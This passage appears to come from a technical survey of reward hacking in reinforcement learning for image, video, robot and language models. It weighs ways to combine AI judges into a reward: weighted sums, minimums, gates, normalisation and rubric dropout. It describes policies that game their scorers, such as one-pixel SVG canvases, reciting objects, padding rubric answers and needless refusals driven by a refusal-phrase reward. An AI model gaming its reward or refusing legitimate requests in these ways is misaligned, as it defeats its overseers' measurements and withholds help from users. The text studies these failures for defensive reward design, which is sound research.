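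A judge also loses some of its independence when the designer uses its scores to choose which version of the policy to keep, or to adjust the learning rate or the reward weights. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good, and the judge's average score for each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen version again on new prompts removes this error, but it doesn't remove a bias in the judge itself. For example, a tendency to give vivid colours higher scores will favour the most vivid version every time.

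Rocamonde and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the version with the highest CLIP reward and only then asking a person to rate it, so the rating did not affect the choice. A designer who wants a better selection rule than the training reward can use one judge for selection and another for the final evaluation.

Held-out judges' scores also need to be compared with their scores for the untrained generator. *ReCAST* (2026), which changes how training divides credit among the steps of image generation, used four held-out judges. With a detector-based reward, all four rated its pictures above the standard method's, although the two methods had equal training rewards. But the standard method had fallen below the untrained generator on three of the four judges, so beating it didn't by itself show an improvement over no training.

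### Testing for independence

Different names and architectures don't guarantee different errors, so it is better to measure the errors directly:

1. Collect pairs of outputs for the same prompts. Some pairs should come from early in training, and others should compare an early output with a late one.
2. Ask several people which output in each pair is better, and drop pairs on which they are evenly split. A wrong label makes both judges appear to err together.
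3. Find the pairs that the training scorer gets wrong, and calculate how often the held-out judge is wrong on those.
4. Compare this with the judge's error rate on all pairs.

If the errors of a judge kept out of training are unrelated to the training scorer's, its error rate on pairs that fool the scorer should be about the same as its error rate on all pairs. If the judge is wrong on 30% of all pairs but on 80% of those that fool the scorer, it will miss most exploits.

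Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two judges make the same mistakes. In the test by Hong and colleagues, HPS scored the flawed picture higher in 94 of 202 pairs, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 118. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about $94\times118/202\approx55$ pairs, but the totals allow any overlap from 10 to 94. With an overlap of 94, the aesthetic predictor would correct none of HPS's errors.

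The late outputs matter because judges that err independently on ordinary pictures can still make the same mistakes on strange ones, as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did with text. The designer should also calculate the rates separately for each known type of flaw, since a rare flaw can go unnoticed in an average, as the wrong drawer did.

### How many human ratings are enough?

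People are the most direct judges of whether people like a picture, but small studies miss small declines. Suppose raters compare a late version of the policy with an earlier one, and the late version is slightly worse, so that it wins only 45% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.45\times0.55}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx780$$

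Here 0.05 is the distance from an even split, and halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A late version that wins 40% of the time needs about 190 comparisons, but one that wins 48.5% of the time, as the fall in PickScore under plain DRaFT-LV would imply, needs about 8,700.

The comparisons should use different prompts. Three people who rate the same pair tend to agree, so their ratings contain less information than ratings of three separate pairs. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the three ratings contain as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Repeated checks also raise the risk of at least one false alarm, which is about 40% for ten independent checks at the 5% level even if nothing has changed.

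Luo and colleagues tested their drawer policies on a real robot, with 120 trials per reward. Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion. This 14.2-point difference is larger than the 95% margin of error, which was about 10 points. The Robometer policies' success rate was 2.5 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 13 points lower to 7.5 points higher, so the trials did not establish a difference in success.

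More ratings reduce random error but don't help if the raters can't see the fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A thousand more ratings of the same videos would probably have been favorable too, but a second camera angle or a contact sensor could have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the ball.

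## What the cases imply for rewards built from several AI judges

A designer who adds judges to a reward needs to know which failures the extra judges would catch. Seven of the experiments on images, code, video and robots compare as follows:

| Case | Output | Access to the scorer | What gave way | How people noticed | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, Freiberger and colleagues | Any pixels, or any picture a decoder can make | Gradient, or scores alone | CLIP's embedding space | Comparison with real photographs | Shifting the embeddings, until a new search |
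| Animal pictures, Black and colleagues | Pictures | Scores | LLaVA's count of the animals | Looking at the pictures | Stopping early |
| SVG drawings, Rodriguez and colleagues | Code | Scores | The rendering step, the length formula and CLIP | Inspecting the output | Fixing the render size, removing text elements |
| Image generator, Hong and colleagues | Pictures | Scores | HPS on colour, every scorer on malformed objects | Scores outside the reward, labelled pairs | A scorer for malformed objects |
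| Gradient fine-tuning, Kim and Sim | Pictures | Gradient | HPSv2 where its score changes steeply | A small fall in PickScore | A flattened reward |
| Camera-controlled video, Ma and colleagues | Video | Scores in the main runs | The consistency error, whose depth part falls with blurrier edges and colour part with greyer colours | A fall in HPSv3 | A global error term, alternating rewards |
| Drawer-opening robot, Luo and colleagues | Arm movements | Scores | Recognition of the right drawer | Labelling attempts by outcome | Re-rendering the scene |

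The training reward revealed none of these problems. Whether another judge would have helped depends on what the exploit targeted. Wang and colleagues group exploits by target: surface features, shortcuts that skip the real work, the evaluator, and the environment through which the evaluator sees the output. The one-pixel SVG canvas belongs to the last group, so additional judges would have failed too if they were shown the same tiny image.

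An extra judge helps most if it penalises a fault that the others miss. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier recipe, T2I-R1, whose reward combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model. With the 1B generator, GPT-4o scored the realism of T2I-R1's images at 0.495, compared with 0.481 for HPS and Grounding DINO alone and 0.577 for those two plus ArtifactReward. Adding ArtifactReward, which targets malformed objects, therefore raised the realism score more than adding two general scorers, ORM and the question-answering model, though T2I-R1 may differ from the other runs in more than its scorers.

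### Three components and two kinds of exploit

Suppose a reward has components A, B and C with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy's current output scores 0.6 on each. An exploit of A adds 0.4 to A, takes 0.1 from B and leaves C unchanged. An honest improvement adds 0.1 to all three. The weighted sum changes by

$$0.5(0.4)+0.3(-0.1)+0.2(0)=0.17$$

for the exploit and by 0.10 for the honest improvement, so training favours the exploit. Now add a second exploit that fools all three components and raises each by 0.2.

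| Rule | Current output | Exploit of A | Honest improvement | Exploit of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if B is below 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With the weighted sum, B can't stop the exploit of A, because even if B's score fell to zero, the total would still be 0.62, above the starting value. Taking the minimum of the scores blocks the exploit because B's score has become the lowest.

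Taking the minimum also has drawbacks. If a real improvement raises only A's score, the reward doesn't increase, because B and C still hold the minimum at 0.6. Taking the minimum also rejects a good output if B wrongly gives it 0.5.

The exploit of all three components scores higher than the honest improvement on each one. Any rule whose total never falls when a component rises must therefore rank the exploit at least as high, whatever its weights or thresholds. To reject the exploit, the designer needs a component that scores it lower than the honest improvement.

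### Gates

A *gate* gives zero reward, or a fixed penalty, unless the output passes a check. The policy can't make up for a failed check with points elsewhere, and it gains nothing by passing with a wider margin. But it can settle just inside the limit. If the exploit of A lowered B by only 0.04, B would be 0.56 and the output would pass the gate with a total of 0.79.

Gates work best when a program can check the condition without a perception model. If the code is missing or fails to render, *RefineSVG* replaces the whole visual reward with the harshest penalty. It only subtracts a constant for violating the required response format, so a better picture can outweigh that penalty.

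A gate that relies on a model's decision is subject to that model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, a system that queries a model several times about screenshots of a software agent's work and requires unanimous agreement. This greatly reduced false successes. Requiring unanimity is equivalent to applying the minimum rule to yes-or-no verdicts, and it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

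Ban and colleagues use another kind of gate, which decides whether a component applies to a prompt. One of their components penalises unrequested content, which makes sense for a prompt with strict requirements. But a user who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome a few flowers. A language model therefore labels each prompt in advance, and the component counts only for the strict ones. The model's division into strict and other prompts agreed with human labels for 89.5% of 400 prompts. In the other cases, the reward probably either penalised legitimate choices or left unwanted additions unpunished.

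### Normalisation

Normalisation changes how much influence each component has. Suppose a GRPO group contains the current output, the exploit of A and the honest improvement. If GRPO normalises the weighted sum, the exploit gets an advantage of +1.15 and the honest improvement +0.14. The result changes if each component is normalised before the weights apply:

| Component | Current output | Exploit of A | Honest improvement |
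|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.98 | +1.37 | −0.39 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| C | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Weighted total | −0.63 | +0.18 | +0.45 |

The honest improvement now scores higher because normalisation shrinks A's unusually large differences. Normalisation would shrink a real improvement in A just as much, and it doesn't help against the exploit of all three, which still outscores the honest improvement on every component.

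*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to act as a judge, normalises each reward within the group of outputs for one prompt. As in ordinary GRPO, this magnifies small differences within the group, including noise. Ban and colleagues instead use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps those differences small.

A component that gives every output in the group the same score has no influence under either method. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether a program works. If the judge's score is constant, the ranking depends on the test alone. In an image reward, a detector can likewise stop affecting the ranking when it finds the requested objects in every picture.

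Ban and colleagues report evidence from human voters on a reward that combines normalisation, gates and their veto on detected exploits. On the public Arena leaderboard, where users compare pictures without knowing which model made them, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. Under the usual Elo formula, that 69-point gap means winning about 60% of comparisons. A second generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which means winning about 53%, and the higher score has a margin of ±13 points.

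Their preference scorer was trained on about 5 million votes from the same site, so the result shows that the models suit those voters in particular. Even so, training FLUX.2-dev on that scorer alone eventually made the pictures worse while the reward kept rising. The finished models also average the weights of several separately trained policies, so the result can't be credited to the reward alone.

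### Alternating and resampled rewards

With alternating rewards, the policy trains on one component for some steps, then on another. If the steps are small, their effects roughly add up, and each component's share of the steps acts as its weight. With equal turns, the advantages in the table average −0.19 for the exploit of A and +0.75 for the honest improvement. If A took more than about 56% of the steps, the exploit would have the higher average. The exploit of all three components has a positive advantage on every turn.

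In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the rewarded components at every training step. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions and scored each answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for the prompt. A judge model decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. At each step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for all answers to a prompt so that the scores remained comparable.

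GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. Dropout reduced the decline in Claude's score but did not stop it. For an 8B model trained on science questions, the score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the advantages, dropout only multiplies their average by an overall factor, so it mainly adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion.

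Dropping similar criteria together gave better results. If three near-duplicates are each dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are absent in only 12.5% of steps, and in the rest at least one still rewards the same behaviour. For the same reason, a designer who alternates image scorers should probably treat CLIP, HPS and PickScore as one block.

### Three rewards for a model that reads images

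In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how adding components to the reward affects a policy that gives written answers to questions about pictures. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained with GRPO on one of three rewards.

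R1 checks only whether the policy refused, by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". It does not use the picture or the content of the answer.

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

All three rewards also subtract 0.01 per word, penalise repetition and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

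Even without ambiguous questions, R1 encourages too many refusals. If a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing earns $4.5p-1.5$ on average and answering earns $1.5-4.5p$, so refusing earns more once $p$ exceeds one third. The length penalty lowers that threshold to 23% for a policy that writes 100-word answers and ten-word refusals. In the training set without ambiguous questions (the "clean" set), 36% of questions were risky, so refusing everything would have earned more than answering everything.

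**R2** halves a revised version of these behaviour scores, $b$, and adds credit for words shared with a reference answer:

$$R_2=0.5\,b+3\sqrt{\text{cov}}+\text{reg}$$

Here cov is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and reg stands for the length and repetition terms. Covering a quarter of the words already earns 1.5 points. Refusing an ambiguous question now earns less than answering it.

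**R3** adds a bonus for naming things in the picture and a penalty for unsupported words:

$$R_3=R_2+0.5\,e-0.8\,h$$

A larger model had listed about 19 visible things per image. If a response mentions a share $s$ of them, the term $e$ is $1.5\sqrt s$. The penalty $h$ is twice the share of the response's content words that appear in neither that list nor the reference answer. R3 scales both terms down when a response refuses a risky question.

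A policy can improve both terms by reciting objects. Suppose a response has 20 content words, half of them unsupported, and mentions none of the listed objects. Naming ten of them raises the bonus by 0.54 and lowers the penalty by 0.27, while the added length subtracts 0.10. The response gains 0.71 points without becoming more accurate.

#### The oracle judge and its measures

The evaluator, or *oracle*, was Qwen3-VL-235B. It saw the picture, the question, the risk label, a reference answer and the policy's response. It labelled a response as hacking if, for example, the response ignored the question, refused without need or collapsed into a short template. The *Reward Hacking Rate* (RHR) is the share of responses with this label:

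$$\text{RHR}=\Pr[\text{oracle labels } y_{\text{RL}}\text{ as hacking}]$$

The *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* (NRFR) counts only questions on which the training reward $r$ scores the trained policy's response above the SFT model's:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr[\text{oracle labels } y_{\text{RL}}\text{ as hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})]$$

In several clean runs with R1 and R2, NRFR was higher than RHR, which shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures, but NRFR doesn't check whether the SFT response was already bad. If the SFT model and the trained model both refuse a harmless question, and the trained model uses fewer words, its reward rises and the refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure.

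A direct comparison gives better evidence of harm. The oracle also scored the trained and SFT responses to each question from 0 to 10. With R1, the average score fell by 0.98 for the 2B model and by 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower than the SFT model's.

#### Scale and the evidence term

The table gives the Reward Hacking Rate on clean data.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
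|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3, keyword evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but switching to R2 lowered the 2B model's rate more than switching to R3 did. R2 also raised average quality at every size, although at 32B the oracle still scored 26.4% of responses below the SFT model's. Ambiguous questions made hacking more common, raising the 2B model's rate to 48.1% with R1, 30.6% with R2 and 36.7% with R3.

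R3 checks more than R2, yet its hacking rate was higher at all four model sizes. The clean test set has only 320 questions, so the difference at 2B is about seven responses, well within random error. A real effect is more likely because the difference has the same direction at every size, and a plausible reason is that objects are easy to recite.

Yao and colleagues also replaced the two keyword terms with a semantic judge. It gives +2 if the picture supports the response, +0.5 if the picture partly supports it and −2 if it doesn't, and the reward includes half of this score. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with R2 to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the verifier is.

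That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The semantic judge was tested on chart questions and the keyword version on the safety questions. Qwen3-VL-235B also served as both the semantic judge and the oracle, so the policy had trained on its evaluator's judgments. A cleaner test would use both verifiers on the same questions and a different model as the oracle.

In a separate stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for near misses and −1 for almost everything else. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses counted as hacking, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. At 2B, GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so its hacking rate may be lower partly because training had not yet raised the reward as far.

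### When cheap criteria pay for a missing one

Rubrics for language models show the weakness of weighted sums on a larger scale, because a rubric may have dozens of components. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. It measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. For example, an appropriate answer must state an emergency referral clearly and not bury it in other advice.

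The reward was open to exploitation before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test how the reward changed. Merely naming a relevant item raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then grouped the same criteria so that a group counts only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, a group with weight $w$ adds $w\prod_i p_i$ to the average reward, where $p_i$ is the chance of meeting criterion $i$. Suppose a group has a weight of 0.3 and the policy makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time, mentions hydration 50% of the time and meets a third criterion 90% of the time. In a sum with weights of 0.1 each, raising either of the first two chances by 40 percentage points adds 0.04 to the average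 reward. With the group rule, the same increase adds 0.054 for the emergency decision and 0.022 for hydration.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
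| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

A *failure clause* names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit. Changing the rule helped far more than changing the weights or the length of the answers. But partial credit and a single overall grade worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so strictness itself doesn't explain the gain. None of these rewards still credits each criterion separately.

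Every trained version in the table was still much less appropriate than the untrained model. Supervised training on example answers, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 but lowered scores on a medical exam and a science test. When all the criteria were merged into one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

### Better judges of an incomplete rubric

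Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak or a strong judge and evaluated it with three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three evaluators rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

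A stronger judge gave much less undeserved credit, but the answers still got worse overall. On the medical questions, the three evaluators preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model for 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

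About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A policy that keeps adding material will satisfy such a rubric. The two explanations are compatible, since a weighted sum rewards additions and an incomplete rubric doesn't penalise the damage they do. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, though, removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so adding a few prohibitions had little effect.

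Image checklists have the same imbalance. For their 10,000 prompts, Ban and colleagues generated 182,000 questions about requested content and 26,000 about unwanted content. Questions about unwanted content would make up an eighth of a single pooled checklist. The researchers instead normalise the two scores separately and weight them equally, which gives unwanted content far more influence on strict prompts.

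### Several judges for the same answer

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and treats hacking as growth in the bias. As with image scorers, averaging the judges' scores does not remove a bias they share.

Ignoring answers on which the judges disagree can work better than averaging their ratings on every answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Used alone, the judges produced policies that scored 0.296 and 0.338 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Averaging their ratings produced a score of 0.307, lower than using the stronger judge alone. When training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than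 30% of the scale, the score rose to 0.347.

If A, B and C in the worked example all measured the same quality, this rule would catch the exploit of A, because the judges' scores for it range from 0.5 to 1.0, and the policy would learn nothing from it. The exploit of all three would pass, because the judges agree about it. The rule makes less sense when the components measure different things, since a picture can match its prompt perfectly and still be ugly.

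Liu and colleagues got their best score, 0.364, by also giving more weight to the more confident judge. But that pair of judges included GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the benchmark. The smaller gain, from 0.338 to 0.347, is more reliable evidence because neither of the judges used for it graded the benchmark.

Agreement among judges can also suppress good outputs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Twelve of the 750 training questions asked for capitals of former states, and Llama-3.1-8B already knew all twelve. A strict judge rejected eleven of the model's twelve correct answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers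 blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

The researchers confirmed the cause by setting those twelve verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, refusals of former capitals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected all twelve. A majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the resulting policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

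The policy learned particular wrong answers from a lenient judge, but these had little effect on other questions. A shared fault therefore seems to do most damage when it concerns a kind of output that the policy can recognise. The minimum rule and strict gates increase this risk, because one mistakenly low score is enough to reject an output. Yue and Vance did not test image generators, but a generator could plausibly learn to avoid an unfamiliar style of art if its scorer undervalues it.

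### What carries over between vision and language

The arithmetic of combined rewards applies to any kind of output, but the defences against small pixel changes, such as flattening a reward or hardening an encoder against faint noise, have no direct equivalent for text. An image generator can alter every pixel slightly, and the designer can pass the scorer's gradient back to the generator's weights, but a language model chooses among whole words and usually learns from scores alone.

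The visual exploits most similar to text exploits are those that policies found from scores alone, such as writing the number above the turtles or covering an icon with ornaments. A text policy can similarly pad its answer or assert that it is correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that satisfy a criterion's literal wording but miss its meaning. A policy that adds a label to make a drawing "understandable" does this too.

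Some warning signs are easier to obtain for text. Mahmoud and colleagues compare how probable the policy finds an answer with and without the rubric in its instructions. A shrinking gap means that the policy has learned to do without the rubric what it can do with it. This measure doesn't require another judge, and it tracked the evaluators' score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The equivalent probability for a diffusion model, that of a finished picture, is much harder to calculate.

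Counting likely exploits before training should work for either medium when the policy learns from scores alone. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines how often the policy already produces an exploit with how often the judge accepts it. For two kinds of exploit under one judge, even the highest rate measured implied fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per training step, so the researchers did not run the training. The count is less useful with reward gradients, which can lead a generator to pictures it would almost never have sampled.
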